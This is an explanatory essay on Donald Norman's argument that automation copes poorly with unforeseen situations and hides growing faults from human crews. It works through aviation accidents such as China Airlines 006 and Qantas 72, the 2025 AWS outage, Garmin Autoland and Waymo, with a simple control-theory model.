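# Why automation fails in unforeseen situations and communicates poorly with human crews

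## Norman's argument and the ideas it rests on

Automation is equipment or software that does a task a person used to do or could do. Examples include an autopilot that holds an airliner at its assigned altitude, cruise control in a car, and the system that regulates temperatures in a chemical plant. The term covers monitoring as well as control. Wiener and Curry (1980) pointed out in *Flight-Deck Automation* that a cockpit alarm is automation too, since it does the watching that a crew member would otherwise do.

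Much automated equipment handles the routine part of a job while a person watches, ready to step in if something goes wrong. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that this arrangement sometimes fails badly because automation had become capable enough to take over routine control but not to handle every abnormal situation, meaning any state of the equipment or its surroundings outside routine operation. Automation also contributed to these failures, he said, because it could not keep the people in charge informed as human colleagues do for one another.

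### The control loop

Norman took his vocabulary from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-regulating systems. A controller needs a desired state, a measurement of the actual state, and a way to move the actual state towards the desired one. It repeatedly measures the actual state, compares it with the desired one and applies a correction. If r is the desired value and y the measured one, the error is e = r − y, and the simplest controller applies a correction u = K × e, where K is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller responds to the error. Feedback is the information returned about what the system is doing and with what effect. Engineers call the whole circuit the control loop.

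An autopilot is an example of this loop. Suppose an aircraft is flying on a heading of 240 degrees and the pilot turns a knob to select 270, due west. The error is 30 degrees. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, describes what happens next. The equipment reads the current heading and bank angle, calculates which way and how far to turn, and selects a suitable bank, usually 30 degrees or less. Motors called servos then move the control surfaces. As the aircraft turns, the error shrinks to zero and the wings level. If a gust pushes the aircraft off its heading, the error reappears and the servos correct it. Once the pilot has turned the knob, the cycle needs no human input, and the FAA warns that the autopilot will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out.

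A flight contains several such loops, one inside another. In the innermost, as Wiener and Curry described it, a device damps a swaying motion that is usually too fast for people to control, and the crew doesn't have to adjust anything. The next loop out is moment-to-moment steering, followed by navigation from one point on the route to the next. The outermost loop consists of rare decisions, such as diverting to another airport. Machines took over the inner loops first, and by the 1980s they were also doing much of the navigation.

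### From operating to supervising

A pilot who flies by hand is said to be "in the loop" because the pilot takes the measurements by eye and makes the corrections by hand. Norman acknowledged that manual control meant a heavy mental workload and relied on people staying alert and accurate all the time. Its great advantage was that someone who had to make every correction could hardly avoid knowing what state the aircraft was in.

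When the autopilot takes over the corrections, the pilot becomes a supervisor. HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The pilot still has a controller's duties. Under the FAA guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022), each pilot must be fully aware of the aircraft's current and desired path and fully capable of flying it by hand, and the pilot flying counts as controlling the airplane whether the automatic systems are on or off. But the pilot no longer gets the information that came from making the corrections. A person who supervises a system without an up-to-date understanding of its state is "out of the loop".

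Norman took his example from the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who had described the control room of a modern paper mill. The operators had once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Later they sat above it in an air-conditioned glass room, where their meters did not give them the same knowledge of the mill. Norman worried about the mental isolation that came with the physical distance, which he thought harmless in itself.

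### The charge of overautomation

Norman was responding to a decade of growing criticism of automation. Wiener and Curry wrote in 1980 that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit function but whether they should, and they suspected that cockpit automation had already "passed the point of optimality". They also understood why it was attractive. Microprocessors were getting cheaper, more than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to human error, and a 3% saving in fuel could have raised one large American airline's profits by 23%.

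They also cited accidents, including one involving a device that automatically feathers the propeller of a failed engine, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow to cut drag. The device was meant to keep a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a power failure on takeoff. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose caused it to feather the right propeller, although that engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and so made the error the device was meant to prevent. The plane came down in the Pacific, with loss of life.

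*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) extended the criticism to industrial plants, where designers left the operator to monitor the equipment and take over when it failed. By the end of the decade the aviation industry shared the worry. NASA, the FAA and industry held a workshop on the subject in August 1988, and Norman and Orlady (1989) edited its proceedings, *Flight deck automation* (this Norman is Susan Norman of NASA). In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) listed crashes and near-crashes associated with automation or, in his preferred wording, with the interaction between crews and automation. In some, a warning device had failed, while in others the equipment had worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. Billings also quoted the US airlines' 1989 safety plan, which expressed doubt that the maximum available automation was always appropriate.

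These critics feared "overautomation." In their view, too much automation takes people out of the control loop, weakens their skills, lowers their morale, and fails when they need it most. The natural remedy is to automate less.

Norman agreed with the list of troubles, but he also conceded that automation had made flying safer, which weakens the case for that remedy. Accident rates had fallen closely in line with the introduction of automatic equipment, he noted, and most people credited the equipment. Billings was more cautious, describing accident rates as level or declining over ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft. Later figures support Norman's reading. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 90% lower in jets whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits of flight than in the generation before them. Across all airliners, according to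 industry figures in Airways, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Airbus sells the aircraft, and training, maintenance and air traffic control have improved too, so automation should not get credit for the whole gain. Still, anyone who wants to remove automation from cockpits has to explain why that would not lead to more deaths.

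### The argument in six premises

Norman wrote his report for a Royal Society discussion meeting on human factors in high-risk situations, held in London in June 1989. It appeared the next year in the meeting's volume, *Human Factors in Hazardous Situations*. He drew his examples from aviation because he considered it the best documented of industries: an autopilot that masked a loss of engine power, another that masked a fuel leak, and a captain who collapsed at the controls without his first officer noticing. The argument that he built on them comes to this:

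1. Automation does routine control well. It saves fuel, keeps schedules in bad weather and improves the consistency of the work.
2. It cannot handle every abnormal situation.
3. When it reaches its limits, people must take over.
4. People can take over in time only if something has kept them up to date with the state of the system. Otherwise they must begin by working out what is wrong, at the moment when stress and workload are highest.
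5. People who share a task keep one another up to date as they work, largely through informal talk.
6. Automation does not do this. It corrects a growing problem without remark until it can correct no further.

In *Problem of Automation*, Norman (1990) concluded that the fault lies in poor feedback and interaction rather than in automation itself. He attributed the trouble to automation's "intermediate level of intelligence" and wrote that designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

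In the sixth premise, Norman used "feedback" to mean information that reaches people's attention, which a needle on a dial may not do. He did not claim that the crews in his cases lacked information in the technical sense. An autopilot of that period turned the same control wheel that the pilot would turn, so anyone who looked at the wheel could have seen the correction growing. His point was that no person or machine drew attention to it. This standard is sensible, but it makes the premise hard to test, because after almost any accident an investigator can find some cue that was on display and argue about whether it was noticeable enough.

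Norman used two thought experiments to separate his view from the overautomation complaint. In the first, a captain hands control to the autopilot. In the second, the captain hands control to the first officer, who flies by hand. The captain has left the manual control loop in both cases, so if leaving it were the root of the problem, both should be equally dangerous. Norman thought they would not be. A first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would eventually mention it and wonder aloud why, and the captain would start looking for the cause. The autopilot would hold the wheel over without alerting the captain.

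The case of the collapsed captain involved no automation, yet the same kind of failure occurred. The captain habitually left his first officer's calls unanswered, so his silence after he collapsed raised no alarm. Norman took this accident and the imagined flight together to show that the harm comes from silence, whether a person or a machine is flying. Those two cases are thin evidence for such a broad claim. A first officer not only talks more than an autopilot but also understands what an aircraft is for and wants to survive the flight. Norman knew that the comparison needed an experiment and said he was planning one.

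In Schwartz and Gilhooly's *Book reviews* (1991), Schwartz found that feedback and accountability recurred across the volume's fourteen papers, and he cited Norman's fuel leak as an example. He judged it safest to keep the human decision-maker continuously informed of what a system is doing and why.

### Why designers leave feedback out

Norman attributed the lack of feedback in expensive equipment partly to designers' insensitivity, but mainly to the machine working without it, which he thought a perfectly natural reason. An engineer who has to build a device that holds a heading has finished once it does so. The device has feedback in the control theorist's sense, because a sensor returns the measured heading to the computer. Feedback from the computer to the pilot does not help the device hold its heading in normal operation. Tests of routine performance therefore will not reveal that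 this feedback is missing, and it becomes valuable only when the device fails.

A designer cannot repair the omission afterwards by adding alarms. An alarm usually sounds when one instrument crosses one threshold, and large aircraft already had hundreds of them. Wiener and Curry counted 455 separate warnings and cautions on the Boeing 747. Norman wanted something closer to the running conversation of a good crew, continuous and unobtrusive, with its amount and form adapted to the people and the problem. He admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for one particular fault, such as an autopilot that is holding more and more rudder, but the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and there was no general method. Attempts up to then gave people either too little information or constant, unwanted comments, like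 those of a back-seat driver.

### Less intelligent, or more

Norman's advice to make automation either less or more capable implies that an intermediate level of ability is the worst. Less capable automation would leave people doing enough of the work to stay informed. Wiener and Curry had already suggested a similar problem with reliability. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment seldom need to. Equipment in between may be the most dangerous, because operators come to trust it and are unprepared when it fails.

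Norman leaned toward making automation more capable, and wrote that the real trouble was that it was "not powerful enough". That phrase covers two separate abilities. A machine might learn to handle every abnormal situation, in which case it would need no human operator and, as Norman pointed out, no feedback to one. Or it might still fail now and then but keep its human partners informed, so that they were ready when it did. Progress on one ability does not bring progress on the other, and a machine that handles more situations but reports no better could leave its supervisor less aware of what it is doing than before.

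Norman's later summaries do not always separate how capable the automation is from how well it communicates. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, Norman (2005) recalled having argued for "no automation or full automation", which is starker than what he wrote in 1989 and excludes an imperfect machine that communicates well. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) returned to his original position, calling automation most dangerous when it is mostly complete and asking that cars alert drivers when the automatic system is nearing its limits.

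Norman's argument depends on the claim that abnormal situations the equipment cannot handle will keep arising. He thought engineers could not list them all in advance and build in a response to each. If they could, the machine's lack of feedback would do no harm. In any complex task, he wrote, people should always expect unexpected events, but they cannot know beforehand what type will occur.

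## Abnormal situations that designers did not foresee

A good deal of automation exists to deal with abnormal situations. For example, designers expected that engines would sometimes fail, decided what should happen and built a device that feathers the failed engine's propeller. Norman's second premise, that engineers cannot list every abnormal situation in advance, is true only if other situations arise that designers did not expect, and it matters only if those are frequent or serious enough to worry about.

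### Three kinds of abnormality

An abnormal situation may be a foreseen failure, for which software or a checklist already provides a response. It may be a known failure in circumstances the standard response doesn't suit, so someone has to adapt the response. Or it may be new, with no prepared response. Only new situations are completely unforeseen, but automation can also fail to handle a known failure in unusual circumstances.

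In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, applied his scheme to airline pilots. Skill-based performance is practised behaviour that needs little conscious attention, such as flying by hand in clear weather. In rule-based performance, a pilot recognises a familiar problem and applies a stored rule such as "if this happens, do that". When no stored rule fits, the pilot must turn to knowledge-based performance, which means reasoning from an understanding of how the aircraft works, thinking of possible solutions, and trying them out in the air or in imagination.

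In Rasmussen's scheme, pilots rely mostly on skill in routine flying, on rules for foreseen failures, and on knowledge in new situations. The scheme did not separately cover rules that almost fit, and Sarter and colleagues added a step in which the pilot adjusts a rule before applying it. Engineers have automated many skill-based tasks and some rule-based ones because they can specify what the equipment must sense and how it must respond, but they can't do this for a situation nobody has thought of.

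One accident in the study shows how easily a rule can fail to fit the situation. In September 2017, an Air France Airbus A380 flying from Paris to Los Angeles lost the fan and air inlet of one of its four engines. The flight management computer calculated that the other three could hold a steady speed at about 34,600 feet. That altitude proved too high, because the computer's model included the loss of an engine but not the extra drag from the damage. The captain descended in steps until the speed held at 29,000 feet, then went down to 27,000 to reduce the strain on the engines.

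In January 2008, ice collected inside the fuel system of a British Airways Boeing 777 on its way to London. The ice came loose on the final approach and restricted the fuel supply to both engines less than a minute before touchdown. No procedure existed for losing thrust on both engines so close to the ground. The captain partly retracted the flaps to reduce drag and extend the glide. This carried the aircraft over an antenna array, and it came down about 330 metres short of the runway. All 152 people on board survived.

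An unforeseen situation can become a foreseen one. When a TACA Airlines crew lost both engines in a storm in 1988, they had no checklist for a double failure, so they used the single-engine checklist on each engine in turn. Once investigators have studied an accident like that, manufacturers can write a procedure for the failure, which is then foreseen for later crews. New equipment, however, introduces new unforeseen situations. Whether a situation is unforeseen therefore depends on the design and the date.

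### Why no design covers everything

A controller chooses its actions only from its readings of the world. Suppose two different states of the world produce the same readings but require different actions. Whatever rule the designers chose, the controller takes the same action in both states, so it is wrong in at least one of them. It cannot detect the error because it has no information beyond those readings. An extra sensor might distinguish the two states, but engineers add sensors only for differences they have thought of, and each new sensor can fail in its own ways.

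For example, a wing that meets the air at a dangerously steep angle and a broken sensor that reports a steep angle may look identical to a computer. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS relied on a single sensor of this kind and pushed the nose down when the reading was too high. False readings set it off on two flights in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe such automation as "literal-minded", by which they mean that it can't tell whether its model of the world is the world it is actually in. Its actions are right for the model and can be disastrous in reality. The warning is an old one: Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. (The Wiener who wrote with Curry about cockpits was Earl Wiener.)

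In 1956, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the problem a numerical form, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances, its controller has R different responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the controller can produce that outcome for at most R disturbances, and there must be at least D/R outcomes in all. With twelve disturbances and four responses, there will be at least three outcomes. If only one is acceptable, the controller will sometimes fail, and it would need twelve responses to succeed every time.

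The number of possible disturbances grows very fast with the number of components. Forty components that can each be either working or broken have about a trillion combined states, not counting weather or partial failures. Engineers cope by assuming that most combinations behave like others they have studied or are too rare to matter. These assumptions are usually right, but unforeseen situations often arise when one of them is false.

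Ashby's conditions also allow a controller to use one response for many disturbances, without identifying which has occurred, if that response leads to a safe outcome under all of them. A train's emergency brake works like this, because a stopped train is safe in most circumstances. An airliner at 37,000 feet has no fallback this simple. The harm from incomplete coverage will depend a great deal on whether such a fallback exists, a factor that Norman's argument omits.

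The argument proves only that nobody can guarantee full coverage in an open environment. It doesn't establish how often uncovered situations occur, or that a person would do better in any of them. Pilots also act on finite models and imperfect readings. In 2005 a Tuninter airliner ran out of fuel because its fuel gauges, made for a smaller model, still showed plenty when the tanks were empty. Sixteen of the 39 people on board died. The crew's model of the world was wrong in the same way that a computer's can be. Surprise also slows people down, and the kind of experience they have seems to affect how much. In a small study reported by Werfelman (2023), airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed.

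People have an advantage when they can get information that the equipment has no sensor for. After an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the second officer walked back into the cabin, looked out, and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. To correct the fuel imbalance between the wings, the automatic procedure called for opening valves to send fuel from the sound wing into the damaged one. This made sense for unevenly filled tanks but not for a tank with a hole in it, and the crew declined to do it.

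### Accidents in which the pilots helped

Sarter and colleagues studied what pilots contribute in such cases, since accident statistics mostly record what pilots do wrong. They reviewed 92 publications and then analysed fourteen airline accidents between 1988 and 2018 that had ended better than expected. Most of the accidents came from an FAA database of lessons learned and a pilots' union's airmanship awards. Two researchers sorted the crews' actions into Rasmussen's levels and checked each other's work.

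Because the study chose cases with good outcomes, it can show in detail how pilots sometimes devise solutions that no procedure contains, but not how often they succeed. The researchers also deliberately left crew errors out of the analysis, although US accident investigators had criticised one of the crews, on an Aloha Airlines flight that lost a large piece of its cabin roof in 1988, for descending too fast in the damaged aircraft. In half the accidents, extra pilots happened to be on board and helped, so the results don't transfer easily to an ordinary crew of two.

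From these accidents, Sarter and colleagues drew up a list of "edge and corner cases" that they expected to require people for the foreseeable future. Engineers call it an edge case when one operating condition reaches its extreme, such as an aircraft at its maximum speed, and a corner case when several do so at once. The list uses the terms more broadly, for situations in which the designers' model left something out. It begins with hidden structural faults, such as the cracked oil pipe that destroyed an engine on Qantas 32. Someone then has to assess the damage and work out how the aircraft will now fly, and the researchers knew of no technology that could inspect an aircraft's structure from the outside during flight. The list also includes hidden software faults; "n+1" problems, in which designers have planned for n kinds of failure and one more occurs, as when United Airlines Flight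 232 lost all three of its hydraulic systems; and coupled failures, in which one broken part damages or disables others and sets off a flood of alarms.

The study also compares three of the pilots' successes with two accidents that ended much worse. All five flights lost both engines. One of the accidents was the Tuninter flight. In the other, a TransAsia aircraft was taking off from Taipei in 2015 when a fault in the automatic feathering system shut off the thrust of one engine. The crew then shut down the working engine, the same mistake the Swift Aire crew had made decades earlier, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. The researchers pointed to poor communication and signs of confusion or panic. Conditions also differed, particularly altitude, so five flights can't settle how much the crews' conduct mattered, but they do show that having people in the cockpit doesn't always make up for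 what designers failed to foresee.

The forecast that pilots will still have to handle new situations rests partly on a 2021 account of what AI lacked, including common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to keep learning after deployment. That account is already dated, and claims about how current AI agents behave in unfamiliar conditions need separate evidence. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the 2021 account.

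### Qantas Flight 72

The study's example of a hidden software fault is also one of the best-documented cases of a controller facing conditions its model did not cover. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight control computers with airspeed, altitude and other data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers could compare the units' readings and disregard a faulty one.

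According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the computers normally averaged the angles from the first two units. If either angle differed markedly from the other two readings, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a momentary false reading, or spike, very well, but it failed if another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired.

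On this flight the first unit began producing spikes in all its data. Its processor probably caused many of them by attaching one quantity's value to another's label, as if marking an altitude as an angle. The unit sent out the false air data as valid and gave the crew no relevant fault message. None of its built-in tests could detect this kind of error. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve of them seriously.

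The designers had provided for a unit that gave wrong data, but they had not fully considered one that gave it in frequent spikes and marked it as valid. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed this weakness. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which it had affected an aircraft's path, and that rate was within the certification limit for an effect this severe.

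The case is good evidence that designers miss things, but weaker evidence that pilots save the aircraft when this happens. The autopilot had disconnected when the spikes began, and the captain flew by hand for most of what followed. Sarter and colleagues credit him with working out that his own display was unreliable and using the first officer's and the standby instruments instead. He brought the aircraft back to its altitude within about 20 seconds each time, and he did not hand over to the second autopilot. The crew diverted to Learmonth on the Australian coast and descended in wide turns, keeping the speed down in case the nose dropped again. But they could not have stopped the first pitch-down, because the command came from computers that stay between the pilot's controls and the tail even when a person is flying. The crew never found the cause, and a three-year investigation could not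 determine exactly what had gone wrong inside the unit. The ATSB thought a worse outcome from this particular fault was very unlikely.

Airbus sent out a bulletin eight days after the accident. ATSB (2011) recorded in a separate safety notice that Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could no longer affect it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The same kind of error can occur without any broken hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other businesses, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, and they change too often for people to update by hand as machines fail or join.

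According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, put the plan into effect. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed. The sequence on the night of 19 October was as follows:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and started to apply it. It made this check only once, at the beginning.
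2. It then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it and was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor finished by cleaning up plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.

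At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's address record for the region went blank. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Each program had run as written, but the designers had assumed that Enactors would apply plans quickly enough that a plan that was newer at the start would still be newer at the end. AWS had added extra copies of the Enactor for reliability, and this allowed one to overtake another.

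Engineers traced the problem to the DNS records within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., which exposed a second failure. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it now tried to renew all the connections at once. There were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue, and the program stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so the engineers had to rely on what Rasmussen calls knowledge-based performance, which includes trial and error. They tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queue.

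Automatic protection then made the disruption worse. New machines came into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed their health checks although nothing was wrong with them, and the automation removed working capacity. Engineers switched off that response at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began. The customer support site was also affected. Its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond, but the system returned invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate users. The A330's computers had been similarly vulnerable to false data that appeared to arrive normally.

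Woods calls the outage a "benchmark failure" that shows how a breakdown in one layer of connected systems can disable services that seem unrelated. He compares it with a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that connections between automated systems can spread an otherwise isolated failure, and that complexity can turn a designed backup into something like a single point of failure. The two fields look alike in that respect, but they differ in how much time people have. AWS's engineers could spend an hour and a half on an experiment, while the British Airways crew had less than a minute. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide, but concluded that the automation should return once it had fixed them.

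### Emergencies that automation handled

There is also some impressive evidence that automation can handle emergencies. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, land, brake to a stop and shut down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. On 20 December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver, its first landing in a real emergency.

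According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, with two pilots and no passengers, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. They were conscious and could have taken over, but the operator said they chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the emergency system. They monitored it and stayed ready to fly by hand. Autoland landed the aircraft without trouble, and the aircraft flew home the next day.

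Autoland goes further than the autopilots Norman had in mind, which held a course and left emergencies to the crew. Two trained pilots judged it the safer choice in an emergency whose cause they did not understand. Autoland is as close as an aircraft can come to the train's emergency brake. It did not have to identify the cause, because landing at a suitable airport is a good response to pressure loss, a pilot's collapse and many other problems.

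The system also falsely announced "pilot incapacitation" in its automatic radio messages, because it could not distinguish an unconscious crew from one that had decided not to interfere. The error did no harm, but it confused people on the ground. Good Morning America carried an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, and the operator had to deny reports that its pilots had been incapacitated.

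A single landing is limited evidence. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found that it was still the only recorded real activation ten months later. Pressure loss was also one of the events Garmin had designed the system to handle, so this was a foreseen failure that the automation managed well. The landing doesn't show what would have happened if the same fault had damaged the controls.

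Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. Waymo has an interest in the result and decides where its cars operate. Remote staff can also provide guidance in ambiguous situations, so the record belongs to a system that still includes people. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain away, and city streets produce many odd events. The figures therefore count against the view that incomplete coverage makes automation more dangerous than people.

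On the same day as the Colorado landing, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's taxis stopped in the streets, some at intersections, and the company suspended its service. Its designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they should go, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind and cars waited in traffic for an answer.

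The designers had foreseen a single dark signal and planned a sensible response to it. That response depended on requests arriving a few at a time. During the blackout many came at once, like the rush of renewals that had overwhelmed AWS's server manager two months before. Stopping to ask is a good fallback for one car, but when many cars do it together, they block the streets, including for emergency vehicles.

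### A good average and incomplete coverage

Neither set of evidence refutes the other. An average crash rate combines how often each kind of situation occurs with how often it ends in a crash. If unforeseen situations make up a small fraction q of all trips, then

average crash rate = (1 − q) × rate in foreseen situations + q × rate in unforeseen ones.

Suppose human drivers crash 10 times per million ordinary trips and in 1% of unforeseen situations, while a machine crashes twice per million ordinary trips but in 5% of unforeseen situations. If 100 trips in a million involve something unforeseen, people have about 11 crashes and the machine about 7. The machine is safer overall, even though it is five times as dangerous in the situations its designers missed. At 200 unforeseen situations per million trips, each has about 12 crashes, and beyond that the human drivers are safer. A safety record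 therefore applies only to roughly the same mix of conditions in which the crashes were counted, and a company that moves its cars to a snowier city can't assume they will be as safe there.

The A330 shows that automation can cause one accident and still help to prevent others. Its flight control computers pitched Qantas Flight 72 down so sharply that passengers hit the ceiling, but they also help to explain the low rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents that Airbus reports for jets of the A330's generation.

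A good record is also a poor way to find what designers missed. A fault that appears once in 28 million flight hours has about a one in 2,800 chance of appearing in a 10,000-hour test programme. Longer service improves the odds of finding it, but only if the equipment and conditions stay the same.

The blackout also showed that averages leave out whether failures happen at the same time and place. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars running the same software can all meet the same design gap within a few minutes. A rate per million miles counts a hundred stalled cars the same whether they are spread over a year or all in one neighbourhood on one evening, when they may leave an ambulance with no way through.

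## How automatic control can hide a growing fault

The A330's computers and the AWS programs caused trouble by acting on false or outdated information, but automation can also cause trouble while it works correctly. An autopilot that corrects for a fault keeps the aircraft flying smoothly, so the crew has no reason to suspect a problem. If the fault grows, the first obvious sign may come when the autopilot can't correct any further. Silent compensation means automatically correcting a growing disturbance without telling the people in charge. Norman's sixth premise is based on silent compensation, which he illustrated with a 747 that fell more than 31,000 feet and a three-engined jet whose crew caught a fuel leak in time.

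### From a small error to a large one

Suppose an aircraft on autopilot is slowly losing fuel from its right wing. The wing gets lighter and rises, so the aircraft begins to roll left. The autopilot senses the roll and turns the control wheel slightly to the right, which levels the wings. As more fuel escapes, it turns the wheel further. The pilots check their heading, altitude and bank angle and find them normal. The best evidence of the leak is now the position of the wheel, which shows how much the autopilot is correcting to keep the wings level.

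Control authority is the largest correction that an automatic controller is able or allowed to make. Once the autopilot reaches that limit, it cannot correct any further growth in the disturbance, and the aircraft starts to roll. Switching the autopilot off at this point removes its whole correction, so the pilot has to supply all of it at once, plus the part that was missing.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how abrupt the change can be. The simplest controller, u = K × e, makes a correction in proportion to the error, so it can hold off a steady push only if some error remains. If each degree of error produces a correction of 10% of authority, a disturbance of 50% leaves the aircraft about 5 degrees off its heading, and a pilot may well notice. Engineers can remove this leftover error with a proportional-integral controller:

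u = P × e + I × (error accumulated over time)

P and I are fixed numbers. The accumulated error keeps rising as long as any error remains. The correction therefore grows until it cancels the push, so the better controller hides more of the fault.

Suppose the disturbance grows by 1% of control authority a minute and the integral gain, I, is 2% per degree per minute, so that an error of one degree lasting one minute adds 2% to the correction. A constant error of 0.5 degrees then makes the correction grow as fast as the disturbance, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. The heading stays about half a degree off until the authority runs out at 100 minutes. If each 1% of uncorrected disturbance then turns the aircraft at 2 degrees a minute, after s more minutes it is turning at 2s degrees a minute and the error has reached 0.5 + s² degrees.

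| Minute | Disturbance (% of authority) | Correction (% of authority) | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5° |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5° |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5° |
| 102 | 102 | 100 | 4.5° |
| 105 | 105 | 100 | 25.5° |

An alarm set for a heading error of 5 degrees would sound just after minute 102, less than three minutes before the error passed 25 degrees. A display of the autopilot's effort, with an alert at 30% of authority, would warn the crew at minute 30, leaving them 70 minutes to find the fault before the authority ran out. If they didn't know about the fault and switched off the autopilot at minute 105 with nobody holding the wheel, the rate of turn would jump from 10 degrees a minute to 210.

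The warning is long only because the fault grows slowly. If the disturbance grows by g percent of authority a minute, the alert comes 70/g minutes before the limit, or two minutes when g is 35. The model also holds the effectiveness of the controls constant. On a real aircraft, the controls become less effective as speed falls, so the autopilot may need more and more wheel to counter a constant disturbance.

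### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The autopilot could roll the aircraft with panels on the wings, but it could not use the rudder or turn the control wheel more than about 23 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight almost second by second from the flight data recorder.

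In light turbulence, an automatic system reduced the thrust of all four engines and then, at 10:11:10 Pacific time, increased it again. The outer right engine did not respond. With more thrust on the left than the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll right, so the autopilot turned the wheel left. By 10:12:30 the wheel was about 7 degrees left and the flight was steady. About twelve seconds later the weak engine lost all power. Within half a minute the wheel had moved to about 20 degrees, and at 10:13:43 it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees.

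Until then the aircraft had been banking about 3 degrees to the left. It now began rolling slowly to the right and continued past wings-level at 10:13:58. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to get the nose down faster, when the aircraft had already banked 64 degrees. The wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds, which removed the correction, and then turned as much as 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way.

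The aircraft rolled onto its back and dropped more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots saw the horizon line on their instruments swing to the vertical and concluded that the instruments had failed. The investigators found no sign of a failure and thought the pilots had become disoriented in cloud. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. The forces on the aircraft had torn large pieces off its tail, and two people were seriously injured. The captain landed at San Francisco.

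In Norman's account, the crew did not notice a slow loss of power from the right outer engine because the autopilot compensated for it. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to work out the cause and act.

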